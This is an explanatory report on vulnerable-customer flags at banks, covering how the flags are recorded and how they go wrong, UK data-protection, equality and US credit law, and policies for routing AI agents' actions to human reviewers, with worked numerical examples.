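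When firms share information about a customer's vulnerability, the customer doesn't have to repeat a painful conversation with each one. In the Bristol survey, 67% had found it difficult to tell their bank about their mental health, and 84% were open to firms sharing the information if certain conditions were met. Five years later, when the idea had become known as "tell us once", the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute was still asking in *Too much information* (2023) how much control customers would have and whether sharing would improve their outcomes.

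A register also spreads mistakes. If one firm wrongly records that a customer has dementia, ten others may treat her as if she does, and she will have to find out which of them hold the error. A customer who isn't on a voluntary register may still be vulnerable, because most people who could join may never have heard of it.

### From a conversation to a record

When a customer tells someone at the bank about a vulnerability, that person has to record it as data. *Recording disclosure* (Fitch, Holloway and D'Arcy, 2022) lists three forms the data can take: flags, account notes and support codes. A flag might read only "vulnerable: yes". A note might read "recently widowed, finds calls upsetting". A support code is a standard entry, such as "large print", that software can act on directly.

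The bank needs lawful grounds for keeping vulnerability data, and those grounds affect how much say the customer has. It also has to decide who can see the record, which systems receive a copy and when to delete it. Fitch and colleagues point out that vulnerability can be temporary, fluctuating or long-term, so one deletion date won't suit every record.

Energy companies faced the same problem and spent about two years agreeing on standard codes for their register, including temporary ones for needs such as recovery after a hospital stay. Collard and colleagues found three ways to remove a temporary code: contact the customer to check, let the code expire after an agreed period, or leave it until the customer next gets in touch. The last is the cheapest and leaves the most old codes in place.

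### Seven ways a flag goes wrong

The largest problem is customers who have a characteristic of vulnerability but no flag. The clearest sign of this is an implausibly low count of vulnerable customers. In the FCA's 2023/24 survey of wealth firms, 24% of portfolio managers and 49% of stockbroking firms that had retail clients had not identified any as vulnerable. Wealthier people are less likely to be vulnerable, but Financial Lives puts the share at 37% in households with incomes of £50,000 or more. If a firm had 20 clients drawn at random from those households, the chance that none was vulnerable would be 0.63²⁰, or about 1 in 10,000.

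A stale flag was once right but no longer describes the customer. Some flags go stale quickly. In 2024, about one adult in ten, or roughly a fifth of all vulnerable adults, counted as vulnerable solely because of a life event in the previous 12 months. Unless something else happens to them, they will fall outside the survey's definition within a year. The 12-month limit is a convention, though, and a widower may still be struggling after it passes. The bank can look for stale flags by checking their dates. If it has thousands of bereavement flags from 2021 that nobody has reviewed, many are surely out of date.

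A single yes-or-no marker groups customers with different needs. A blind customer and a customer who has just lost her job may both have "vulnerable: yes" on their records, although one needs audio statements and the other may need more time to repay. The marker does not show an AI agent what kind of care each customer needs. The bank's reports have the same weakness. A bank probably has this problem if it cannot count how many of its flags concern eyesight. One firm in the FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) combined all its vulnerability data because it had too few cases to separate health from life events or financial resilience.

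Free-text notes hold detail that the marker leaves out, but software can misread them. From the note "Customer rang about her mother's dementia", it could flag the daughter as having dementia. Staff also write notes differently, and one small firm in the same FCA review found its notes so inconsistent that it began recording meetings, using a template with a section for vulnerability. A bank can check for missed flags by searching the notes of unflagged customers for words like "blind" or "bereaved" and reading a sample of the results.

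Joint accounts cause trouble when the bank attaches a flag to the account instead of the person. If a wife needs large print, her husband gets it too, which is harmless. It is much worse if a letter to both of them mentions help she requested because he controls her money. Worry about affecting the other account holder also discourages disclosure. One woman told Fitch and colleagues that she didn't want her mental health to affect her husband, because they shared an account and a mortgage. If two account holders have identical flags entered at the same moment, the bank may have flagged the account instead of the person.

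Even a correct flag is useless if it doesn't reach the person or AI agent dealing with the customer. The FCA found that call handlers at some banks and building societies weren't checking the information already on a customer's record. In the FCA's interviews, a blind woman said providers kept asking her to read out reference numbers, and though they always adjusted in the end, they never remembered. An AI agent would check every time, but only in the systems the bank has connected it to. If her flag is in the mortgage system and the agent is connected only to the card system, it will miss the flag and proceed as usual.

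Recording also varies between branches and other channels. The blind customer had no such trouble at her branch until it closed, because staff there could see what she needed. The FCA found identification particularly hard at firms whose services are mainly digital. If a bank has flagged 30% of the customers who use branches and 8% of those who use only the app, it should suspect that it is missing vulnerable app users, though part of the difference may reflect who uses each channel. Customers who use only the app are also the ones an agent is most likely to serve.

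### Flags that software infers

An inferred flag is based on transactions, speech or text rather than on anything the customer disclosed. The simplest method is a list of keywords. One firm in the FCA's July 2026 review has a chatbot that looks for words suggesting vulnerability and passes customers who use them to a suitable team. Another firm, which sells high-risk products, looks for customers whose deposits are large compared with their declared income, then has someone review each case.

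A bank can also search transactions for patterns. *Half of adults think banks should monitor data to spot financial problems* (Mason, 2019) lists sudden drops in income and sharp rises in spending as possible signs of trouble. A more complex model could learn its own patterns from thousands of past cases, or scan call transcripts for signs of confusion.

A flag for financial difficulty is an inference from facts such as a £12 account balance, so checking the flag before acting is different from checking the balance.

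The data behind an inference can also be wrong. One firm in the FCA's review found that its software was miscategorising some tax payments and failing to recognise some gambling transactions. It corrected the rules and reported a 12.8% improvement in accuracy. The FCA does not give the accuracy before or after the change, so it is unclear how reliable the categories are now.

The chatbot's published results also omit how many vulnerable customers the keywords missed and how many others they flagged by mistake. They report that first responses fell from 22 hours to under two minutes and resolution times from four days to under three hours. A message saying "my wife died" contains an obvious keyword, but a bereaved customer who writes "I need to take a name off the account" may be missed. The FCA's March 2025 findings also list using AI to identify vulnerable customers as good practice, without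 giving error rates.

A single accuracy figure can mislead even when it is correct. Suppose a model flags 80% of the customers who have a given characteristic and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. About half of customers have some kind of vulnerability. If the model is looking for any kind, then among 1,000 customers it correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 50, so 89% of its flags are right.

Now suppose the model is used to detect gambling problems, which 2% of customers have. Among 1,000 customers, it correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 98, so only 14% of its flags are right, although the model is as good as before. Software that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. A bank considering such a tool should therefore ask, for each characteristic, what share of affected customers it flags and what share of its flags are correct.

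Even those two numbers depend on what the developer treats as the truth. If the developer trains a model on the bank's existing flags, the model learns to find people like those who disclosed. The training data labels customers who hid a mental health problem from the bank as not having one. If the model correctly identifies such a customer, a test against the same flags counts that as an error. The developer can instead ask a random sample of flagged and unflagged customers about their needs and compare their answers with the model's. Such a survey costs money and requires tact, and some of the people who hid a problem from the bank will also hide it in the survey.

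Errors can also fall unevenly across groups of customers, and an overall error rate can hide this, as it can for an agent's own mistakes. A keyword model might find 80% of the vulnerable customers who write to the bank in their first language but only 30% of those who write in a second language, because its keywords are phrases a native speaker would use. Transaction models will find an online gambler more easily than one who bets with cash, and they have little data on a customer whose main account is at another bank.

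Companies that sell vulnerability tools have a financial interest in how firms read these numbers. MoneyAge's *Half of UK adults have at least one vulnerability characteristic* reports that the managing director of MorganAsh, which sells one such tool, said the Financial Lives figures showed a pressing need for firms to equip themselves with "tools and technology". He was right that a firm claiming to have no vulnerable customers isn't credible, but the number of vulnerable customers doesn't show that a given product finds the right people. A tool that flagged half of all customers at random would match the national figure and still be no better than chance at identifying who is vulnerable.

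People are divided on whether banks should use customers' financial data to identify potential problems. In the 2019 survey that Mason reports, half of UK adults thought their bank should do this.

### A bank with a million customers

In a hypothetical bank with 1,000,000 customers, half are vulnerable, and the bank has correctly flagged 40% of those vulnerable customers. Another 50,000 customers still have flags but are no longer vulnerable.

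| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 200,000 | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| No flag | 300,000 | 450,000 | 750,000 |
| Total | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

One flag in five is wrong, and three in five vulnerable customers have no flag. The assumed figure of 50,000 wrong flags is plausible. If a fifth of the 200,000 correct flags rest only on a recent life event, about 40,000 will be out of date within a year unless the bank removes them.

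The flag is still informative when it is present, because 80% of flagged customers are vulnerable, compared with 50% of customers in general. Its absence is much less informative. Of the 750,000 customers without a flag, 300,000 are vulnerable, so an agent that treats "no flag" as "not vulnerable" will be wrong about 40% of them.

Real records could easily be worse than the example, which treats the disclosure rate as the flagging rate. In its research, the FCA asked people whether they had ever told any financial provider about their vulnerability, so someone who told an insurer about her cancer in 2019 counts even if she never told her bank. The information can also be lost at several points between the disclosure and the AI agent.

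Suppose only half of the 200,000 told this bank, staff made a proper record in 80% of those cases, and 75% of the records reached the system the agent uses. These rates, which are invented, would give 200,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 60,000 correct flags and leave 440,000 vulnerable customers without one. If the number of stale flags falls in proportion, to 15,000, then 925,000 customers have no flag, and 48% of them are vulnerable, compared with 50% of all customers. The absence of a flag is therefore almost useless as evidence at this bank.

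Staff observations, registers and model inferences would add back some of the missing flags. The total number of missed customers also overstates the problem somewhat. About a quarter of vulnerable adults are classed as vulnerable only because of low resilience, and where that means low savings, the agent can often see it from the account balance without a flag.

### Repairs

The most useful fix is to record the customer's support need, meaning what the bank needs to do differently for them, whatever the cause. Fitch and colleagues describe how Lloyds Banking Group does this with a menu in its app and online bank. Customers can choose large print, Braille, easy read or audio CD for their letters, and can say that they use British Sign Language or need to lip-read at appointments. The group can share these choices across its brands, and customers with more complex needs can talk to staff.

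A support need gives an agent something definite to follow. For example, "large print" rules out app-only statements for a customer who can't enlarge the text on her phone. The customer doesn't have to give a diagnosis, although some needs hint at one, as in Fitch and colleagues' example of a hearing loop. The main weakness of menus of support needs is that they work best for communication. A man with early dementia may not recognise that he needs help, and a woman whose partner controls her money can't safely tick a box in an app that he also reads.

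Expiry dates deal with stale flags, but they can do damage if the bank applies them to everything. Suppose that 150,000 of the million-customer bank's 250,000 flags are more than a year old, and that 45,000 of those are stale. The bank could delete all the old flags. Or it could ask those customers whether the flag is still right and keep it unless they say no. If half of them reply, and reply accurately, the results are:

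| | No repair | Delete flags over a year old | Ask, and keep the flag if there is no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 250,000 | 100,000 | 227,500 |
| Stale flags | 50,000 (20%) | 5,000 (5%) | 27,500 (12%) |
| Missed customers | 300,000 (60%) | 405,000 (81%) | 300,000 (60%) |

Deletion leaves the lowest share of wrong flags but protects customers least, because it also removes 105,000 correct flags. A manager who looked only at that share would call it a success. Expiry makes sense for temporary needs, such as help after an operation, but it forces a blind customer to explain her needs again every year.

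Asking customers again costs more, and Collard and colleagues warn that firms could duplicate each other's work if each ran its own contact programme. The wording also matters, because a question like "Are you still depressed?" could put a customer off telling the bank anything in future. "Would you still like large print?" is easy to answer.

Confidence levels help whoever uses the flag to judge how far to trust it. In practice this means keeping the source and date next to each entry, as in these invented records:

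| Support need | Source | Recorded | Next check | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large print | Customer, in the app | March 2026 | When she changes her settings | High |
| Longer calls after a bereavement | Staff, during a call | June 2026 | Ask after 12 months | High, but falling with time |
| Text messages instead of calls | Third-party register | August 2026 | Confirm at next contact | Medium |
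| Might want a gambling block | Model | November 2026 | Offer within 30 days, then delete if declined | About 1 in 7 |

The last figure is the 14% from the gambling example. A bank should trust such a number only after checking it. If the bank contacts 700 customers rated 14%, about 100 should have a gambling problem. If only 20 do, the rating is far too high, though some customers may deny having one.

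These three repairs find few missed customers, because expiry dates, repeat questions and confidence levels apply only to flags the bank already holds. To find the others, the bank has to ask customers who have shown it no sign of vulnerability. It could offer the support menu to everyone when they open an account and again in the app. If one in ten of the 300,000 missed customers chose an option, the bank would gain 30,000 correct entries, which is worthwhile, but it would still miss 270,000 people. The agent could also ask the customer who reads her statements with a magnifying glass. Just before switching her statements, it could show her a sample and ask whether she can read it comfortably. This would give the bank an up-to-date answer even if it had never flagged her.

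## What privacy and equality law allow a bank to do with vulnerability data

Asking a customer whether she can read a sample statement also avoids a legal problem, because if she can't, the bank doesn't need to know why. If it records or infers the reason, it probably holds data about her health, and UK law limits what it may do with that data.

The main law is the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforced it until 30 September 2026, when the Information Commission took over, according to the government's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The regulator still uses the initials ICO.

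### When a flag is health data

Article 9 of the UK GDPR lets a firm use "special category" data only if the firm meets one of a fixed list of conditions. Special category data includes data about health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, so a vulnerability flag can be special category data or ordinary personal data, depending on what it reveals.

Under the ICO's draft *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), an inference is special category data if the firm intends to infer something about a person's health, or to treat her differently because of what it inferred. This applies however confident the firm is, and whether or not the inference is correct. If a gambling problem is a health condition, a bank that uses a model to look for one is processing health data about every customer the model flags, including those it flags wrongly.

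The middle column below applies the ICO's test to some typical records. The ICO has not ruled on these examples.

| Record | Health data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Depression, off work since May" | Yes | It names a condition |
| "Possible gambling problem", from a model | Probably | The bank means to infer an addiction |
| "Large print", chosen in the app | Arguable | It may be only a preference, unless the bank treats it as a sign of poor eyesight |
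| "Wife died in June" | Usually not | It describes an event, not his health |
| £12 left until payday | No | It describes his finances |

An agent that reads free-text notes will come across health data, even if nobody planned it. The ICO gives the example of a fraud system that does not normally use special category data but sometimes does because it handles so many records. The firm needs a legal condition for those cases. However, the Consumer Duty gives the bank a reason to let its agent read the notes.

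### Using health data without explicit consent

Explicit consent is the simplest condition. According to the ICO's *What are the conditions for processing?*, the customer must give it in a clear statement that specifies the type of data and is separate from any other consent. The bank must also offer a genuine choice, and needs to take particular care if it requires consent in order to provide a service. An app menu where customers select their support needs suits explicit consent well, since they are already choosing what to tell the bank.

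Without consent, a bank will usually need one of 23 "substantial public interest" conditions. The closest fit is paragraph 19 of Schedule 1 to the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), on safeguarding economic well-being. The bank must show all of the following:

- It needs the data to protect the economic well-being of an adult who is less able to protect it because of injury, illness or disability.
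- The data concerns health.
- The customer cannot consent, the bank cannot reasonably be expected to get her consent, or asking would undermine the protection.
- The use is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

It also needs a written policy on how it complies and how long it keeps the data.

Suppose staff notice that a man with £60,000 in savings keeps forgetting conversations and has started sending money to a stranger. Paragraph 19 fits this case because he may be unable to consent, or asking him might alert the stranger. It fits less well when a customer phones to say she has depression, because the bank can ask whether it may record this. Paragraph 18 is a similar condition for protecting people at risk from neglect or physical, mental or emotional harm, such as a customer with a violent partner.

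The FCA's wish for firms to record customers' needs does not replace these conditions. If a firm has neither a condition nor valid consent, it cannot use the data however good its reason, according to the ICO's *What are the rules on special category data?*

### Automated decisions and meaningful human involvement

The UK GDPR also limits decisions that a computer takes alone. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the old Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. While the bill was before Parliament, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that people would keep the old protection only for decisions that used special category data.

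The new articles apply when a firm takes, without meaningful human involvement, a significant decision about a person. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect or a "similarly significant" one. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), also a draft, gives refusing an online credit application as an example and says freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be another. Correcting a postcode at the customer's request almost certainly isn't significant.

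Significance depends on the customer as well as the action. The ICO thinks a decision that matters little to most people may be significant for someone at risk. A firm that cannot confidently tell the two groups apart should apply the safeguards to everyone. A bank that scores harm by checking whether a customer has a second card or a low balance already has some of the information it needs to tell them apart, though it would have to trust those checks.

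Human involvement is meaningful, on the ICO's reading, only if a suitably trained person considers the relevant data and has the authority to change the result. This must happen for every decision, before the firm applies it to the customer. Here is how the four approval tiers compare with that standard:

| Approval tier | Meaningful human involvement? |
|---|---|
| The agent acts freely | No |
| Staff check a sample later | No. Most decisions get no check, and the rest get one too late |
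| The action takes effect after a delay | Only if somebody considers each one before the delay ends |
| A person approves the action first | Yes, if she has the facts, the training and the authority to refuse |

If an agent blocks a card at once, the decision is also solely automated, even if a person checks it within 15 minutes. The bank may still let the agent decide if the decision uses no special category data and the bank provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell the customer about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene.

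The law also limits the bank's choice of lawful basis, the justification it needs for using any personal data. The 2025 Act created a basis called "recognised legitimate interest" for approved purposes, including preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. A bank cannot rely on this basis for significant decisions that an agent takes alone, so it would need another for its automated card blocks.

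The articles bind banks now, but the ICO's guidance is still in draft, and a court could disagree with it on the details. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported that the regulator planned to finalise the guidance in the summer and that a statutory code would not take effect before 2027. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described both as forthcoming. The regulator was also collecting evidence on AI agents until 20 November, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, a concept that firms apply inconsistently, according to evidence cited in the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026).

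### Can a health flag create a legal need for a person?

Suppose an agent cuts customers' credit limits on its own, using income and spending data, and the bank provides the Article 22C safeguards. The bank then connects the agent to its vulnerability flags, one of which records bipolar disorder. Under Article 22B, a firm may not make a significant decision by automation alone if the decision is based "entirely or partly" on special category data, unless the firm meets one of three conditions. The ICO says this applies even if the firm uses only a small amount of such data. The bank must therefore either meet a condition or have a person properly consider each decision that uses the flag.

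The first condition is explicit consent. The customer must explicitly agree to the use of all the data behind the decision, including her income and spending as well as her diagnosis. She also needs to know roughly how the agent decides and what the consequences could be.

The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer. The ICO expects a firm to ask whether it could make the decision in a less intrusive way, although "necessary" does not mean absolutely essential. Bank staff have set credit limits for decades, so a bank would find it hard to argue that automating those decisions is necessary.

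The third is that the law requires or authorises the decision. The ICO reads this quite broadly and does not require the statute to mention automation. A bank could argue that the Consumer Duty obliges it to take account of a customer's illness, but the Duty doesn't oblige it to do so without human involvement.

The second and third conditions also need a substantial public interest condition, which leads back to paragraph 19 and its test on consent. The bank can usually ask for consent when a customer is chatting to the agent, so paragraph 19, the condition that best matches vulnerable customers, is hardest to use in the most ordinary case.

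The agent can send someone large-print letters on its own because this is not a significant decision, provided the bank has an Article 9 condition for any health data involved. If a flag only determines which member of staff decides, a person still takes the significant decision. A fixed rule, such as one deferred payment a year for anyone who asks, may fall outside the articles on automated decisions, because the ICO treats a simple rule set in advance by a person as that person's decision.

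Giving an agent only the customer's support need, such as "allow 30 days to reply", is a better compromise than hiding all health data from it. If the bank hid all health data, Article 22B would no longer apply, but the agent would treat a customer with severe depression like everybody else, which could breach the Consumer Duty and equality law. The support need could still count as health data if the bank uses it as a code for illness, but sharing only the need at least keeps the agent from drawing its own conclusions about depression. If a language model receives the whole customer record, the bank will struggle to prove that one note in it had no influence.

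### Equality law and slower service

The Equality Act 2010 applies in England, Wales and Scotland. It defines disability as a physical or mental impairment with a substantial and long-term adverse effect on a person's ability to carry out normal day-to-day activities. "Long-term" generally means at least 12 months. A customer who has just lost her job may have a vulnerability flag without being disabled, and many disabled customers have no flag.

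Under section 20, a bank must make reasonable adjustments where its practices put disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, and it cannot charge them for this. As a service provider, it must also anticipate what disabled people will need. For example, an agent that ends a chat after three minutes of silence will cut off people who type slowly because of a disability. The bank should fix this before anyone complains, and the lack of a vulnerability flag on a customer's record does little to excuse a failure to do so.

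Extra review can itself be discriminatory if it makes flagged customers wait. Three kinds of claim are possible:

| Type of discrimination | Example | Can the bank justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (section 13) | Customers with a "bipolar disorder" flag wait two extra days to have a card unblocked | No |
| Arising from disability (section 15) | A customer waits because of erratic spending that her illness caused | Yes, if the wait is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim |
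| Indirect (section 19) | Everyone marked "vulnerable: yes" waits, and disabled customers are much more likely to have that mark | Yes, on the same test |

Good intentions are no defence to direct discrimination. A bank that slows down customers with a particular diagnosis in order to protect them is therefore in a worse legal position than one that slows down everyone who makes an unusual payment.

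The other two depend largely on the length of the wait. Suppose 30% of disabled customers have a flag, compared with 10% of others, and flagged customers wait two days for large transfers. Disabled customers are then three times as likely to wait. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but if a two-hour check would catch as much fraud, the other 46 hours are hard to defend. A two-minute review may not put anyone at a real disadvantage. The Act also lets a bank treat disabled customers more favourably, so it can move them to the front of the queue.

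### Age and benefit income in US credit law

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans credit discrimination based on race, sex, age, income from public assistance and several other grounds, but not health or disability. Regulation B, which implements the Act, covers existing loans as well as applications, but not ordinary card blocks or wire transfers.

Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use age, as long as it does not mark down applicants aged 62 or over for being old. Any other way of assessing creditworthiness is a "judgmental system". In such a system, a lender may consider age or public assistance only as far as it bears on a relevant element of creditworthiness, such as how long a benefit will last. An agent that reads a customer's file and reasons about it would probably be a judgmental system, even though no person makes the judgment. A lender may also favour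 applicants aged 62 or over, so a bank could have a person review every refusal to them. Making them all wait longer for credit would be much riskier.

Until 2026, Regulation B also recognised an "effects test", or disparate impact, under which a neutral policy could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group more than others without a good enough business reason. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, dates the wording to 1977. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removed the test and stated that ECOA does not recognise such claims (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the FTC also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

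Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not agree with the CFPB. Two civil rights and community development groups sued over the rule on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the NCLC, which represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported that it was the second such suit. ECOA gives a lender a defence if it followed an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, but this would not help a bank that deliberately used a neutral test as a stand-in for age.

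### A refused payment deferral

A customer asks her bank's agent to let her skip one £180 monthly loan payment. The agent reads a note that she has had depression for two years and concludes that she will probably fall behind anyway. It refuses her request, and nobody reviews the decision.

In the UK, the refusal is very likely unlawful. The note is health data, and the refusal is probably a significant decision because a missed payment could damage her credit record, so the bank needs an Article 22B condition. She did not give explicit consent, and a member of staff could have made the decision. Paragraph 19 covers protecting the customer's finances, but the agent used the note to protect the bank's. The bank might reply that the refusal saved her some interest, but it could have asked for her consent in the same chat.

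The refusal may also be discrimination. If the agent refused the customer on the assumption that people with depression don't repay their loans, that is direct discrimination, which the bank cannot justify. If the agent relied on payments she had missed because of her illness, the bank could try to show that the refusal was proportionate.

Adding a human reviewer would solve only part of the problem. If the reviewer considered the case properly before the customer got her answer, the decision would satisfy Article 22B. But the bank would still need an Article 9 condition for using the note, and a reviewer who shared the agent's assumption about depression would discriminate just as much.

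Hiding the note from the agent would not be enough either. Suppose the agent sees only that her income has fallen by 40%, and declines for that reason. Article 22B no longer applies, though the Article 22C safeguards do. But if her income fell because she was too ill to work, she may have a claim under section 15. The bank would have a defence if it could not reasonably have known about her disability, but that is difficult to argue when it has a note about it on file.

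Article 22B also covers favourable decisions. If the agent had granted the deferral because of her depression, the bank would still have had to meet the same condition or involve the same person, although she would have had little reason to complain.

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) would not protect a customer who was refused credit solely because a note on her file said she had depression. She would have to rely on the Americans with Disabilities Act or, for a home loan, the Fair Housing Act. If the note also said that she lived on Social Security disability benefits, and the AI agent counted that source of income against her, the bank would probably breach ECOA, whether or not the effects test applied. If the agent instead refused everyone without wages, people on benefits would suffer most, and the effects test used to cover that kind of policy.

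Neither ECOA nor Regulation B requires a human to take part in the decision. But if the customer was up to date with her payments, the bank may have to tell her the specific reasons for the refusal, so it needs to know the agent's reasons.

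## Whether a vulnerability flag should send an action to a person

UK data protection law calls for a person only in certain significant decisions, so for most actions the bank itself has to decide whether a vulnerability flag should change who approves them. The Consumer Duty doesn't settle the question either. A bank has four main policies to choose from:

| Policy | What a person approves | What the bank assumes about its flags |
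|---|---|---|
| Flag | Every action on a flagged account | They find the customers who need protection, and the reason for the flag matters to every action |
| Flag and harm | High-harm actions on flagged accounts | They find most of the customers whom a serious error would hurt |
| Harm | High-harm actions for every customer | Nothing, as long as the harm score doesn't depend on a flag |
| Adjustment | The same actions as for anyone else, but the agent changes its pace, channel or wording, or offers a person | They record what the customer needs |

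"High-harm" here means a harm score of 3 or 4 on the scale from 0 to 4.

### The case for each policy

The flag policy is easy to explain and audit. The best argument for it is that a bank can't list in advance every way an action might hurt a vulnerable customer. For example, if a controlling partner requests a seemingly harmless change of phone number, the bank's security messages will go to him. A person who reviews every action on the account has some chance of noticing the problem.

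It is hard to find anyone who argues for this policy in full. PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI* (2025) comes closest, advising firms to build in triggers, including signs of vulnerability or emotional stress, that automatically route a customer to a human. But it limits this to cases where AI channels are unlikely to meet the customer's needs, and the human is there to talk to the customer rather than to approve an action in a back office. Grant Thornton's *Vulnerable customers* describes AI that looks for potential signs of vulnerability and recommends next steps or escalation. A bank that combined that tool with the flag policy would send actions to reviewers because the AI had inferred that a customer might be vulnerable.

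The flag-and-harm policy sends fewer actions to reviewers, only those where an error would be serious and the customer is more likely than average to be vulnerable. TheCityUK reports that its members think vulnerable customers often rely more on human interaction to get their needs identified and met. Linklaters says automation is a particular risk for vulnerable customers where human support would have helped. Both statements support considering the customer and the situation together, though neither organisation proposes a rule for approvals.

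The harm policy has the most support. Mills expects firms to automate routine, reversible work and keep human approval for higher-risk activity, and TheCityUK wants clear points at which higher-risk decisions go to a person. Neither makes human review depend on a vulnerability flag. The policy's main advantage is that it protects customers without requiring them to tell the bank anything. One objection is that many of the reviews would be for customers who aren't vulnerable, but they too can be left without food if the bank wrongly blocks their card.

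The adjustment policy is based on the fact that many customers' needs don't affect whether an action is correct. A blind customer who tells the agent to pay £40 to her gas supplier needs a confirmation she can hear, but she doesn't need a person to review the payment. AbilityNet's *AI could make financial services more inclusive* argues that for disabled people, older people and people under stress, the quality of the interface often matters as much as the quality of the advice. Of the sources here, this comes closest to a disability group's view, because AbilityNet is an accessibility charity.

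In its March 2025 review, the FCA similarly found that customers' good experiences tended to come from firms that adapted to them, for example with video calls in sign language, or with letters and face-to-face visits for people who were not online. But the policy does nothing about the agent's mistakes. If the agent blocks the wrong man's card, he can't use it to buy food, even if the message about the block is clearly worded.

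Offering customers a person to talk to is part of the adjustment policy, and much of the pressure for human involvement is about this. In a survey reported in *Vulnerable People Trapped in 'AI Doom loops'*, 35% of financially vulnerable customers who contacted their provider for help reached a human only after significant effort. James Towner of ArvatoConnect, which runs customer service for other companies, said in Retail Banker International that empathy and human judgement are often "the service itself" for someone in financial difficulty or ill health. His company has an interest in that conclusion, but it is reasonable. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* reports that the charity sees a lack of nuance in the financial advice people get from AI chatbots. This evidence supports giving customers someone to talk to, but it has little bearing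 on whether a reviewer should approve their standing orders.

### Reviewers needed and harm prevented

The figures in this example are invented. A bank's agents take 200,000 actions a day. Of these, 25% are on flagged accounts and 4% are high-harm, with the high-harm actions spread evenly across customers. A review takes five minutes and again costs £2.50. A reviewer works seven hours a day, which is enough time for 84 reviews.

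Half of the bank's customers are vulnerable, and 40% of those have a flag. A fifth of all flags are wrong. The 8,000 high-harm actions therefore include 4,000 on vulnerable customers' accounts, of which 1,600 are correctly flagged.

| Policy | Reviews a day | Reviewers | Cost a day | High-harm actions on vulnerable customers that get a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 50,000 | About 595 | £125,000 | 1,600 of 4,000 |
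| Flag and harm | 2,000 | About 24 | £5,000 | 1,600 of 4,000 |
| Harm | 8,000 | About 95 | £20,000 | 4,000 of 4,000 |
| Adjustment | None added | None added | Depends on how many customers want to talk | None added |

The flag policy needs 25 times as many reviewers as the flag-and-harm policy and covers the same 1,600 serious cases. Its other 48,000 reviews are of low-harm actions. If 2% of those actions are wrong and each mistake costs the customer £5, perfect reviewers would prevent £4,800 of harm a day, at a cost of £120,000.

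Suppose the error rate for high-harm actions is also 2%. Then 80 vulnerable customers a day face a serious mistake. Reviewers see 32 of those mistakes under either policy that relies on flags, and all 80 under the harm policy. Reviewers will miss some, but if they catch half of what they see, they protect 16 customers under either flag policy and 40 under the harm policy.

The flag-and-harm policy's one advantage is that 80% of its 2,000 reviews concern a vulnerable customer, compared with 50% under the harm policy. A bank that can afford only 24 reviewers would reach more vulnerable customers by using this policy (1,600) than by picking high-harm actions at random (1,000). It would probably do better still by first reviewing actions with a harm score of 4, whether or not the customer is vulnerable, because nobody can fully undo errors in those actions.

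That advantage also depends on reasonably complete and accurate records. At a bank where only 7.5% of customers have a flag, and a fifth of those flags are wrong, the flag-and-harm policy produces 600 reviews a day and covers 480 of the 4,000 serious cases, or 12%, while the harm policy still covers all 4,000.

The assumption that actions are spread evenly has a limited effect. If vulnerable customers had twice as many high-harm actions as everyone else, the flag-and-harm policy would still cover 40% of vulnerable customers' high-harm actions, unless flagged and unflagged vulnerable customers also had such actions at different rates.

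A more serious problem is that the harm policy still depends partly on flags. If the bank doesn't know that a customer needs large print, it will give a switch to app-only statements a low score and nobody will review it. If 600 of the 2,400 unflagged cases are like this, the harm policy covers 3,400 cases instead of 4,000. The bank could treat every change of statement format as high-harm, but showing each customer a sample statement first would be cheaper.

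### When a delay protects and when it hurts

Suppose a caller who claims to work for the bank persuades a customer that her savings are in danger. She asks the AI agent to send £4,000 to a "safe account", which belongs to the caller. If the payment goes through, the caller may move the money on within minutes. She has a good chance of keeping her money if the bank holds the payment for an hour and somebody phones her.

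The new payee and the unusual amount justify this hold. Suppose 1 in 10,000 ordinary payments is a scam, a vulnerability flag doubles the chance to 2 in 10,000, and the suspicious pattern raises it to 1 in 20. The flag adds very little to that, and a scammer can fool an unflagged customer just as thoroughly, so the bank should hold any payment that fits the pattern, whether or not the customer is flagged.

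The flag is more useful for deciding how to speak to the customer. TheCityUK expects that repeated in-app warnings will not be enough as AI makes scams more convincing, and that firms will contact customers through a different channel when the customers' behaviour looks unusual. A reviewer who sees only the payment details can't find out what the caller told the customer, so someone has to ask her.

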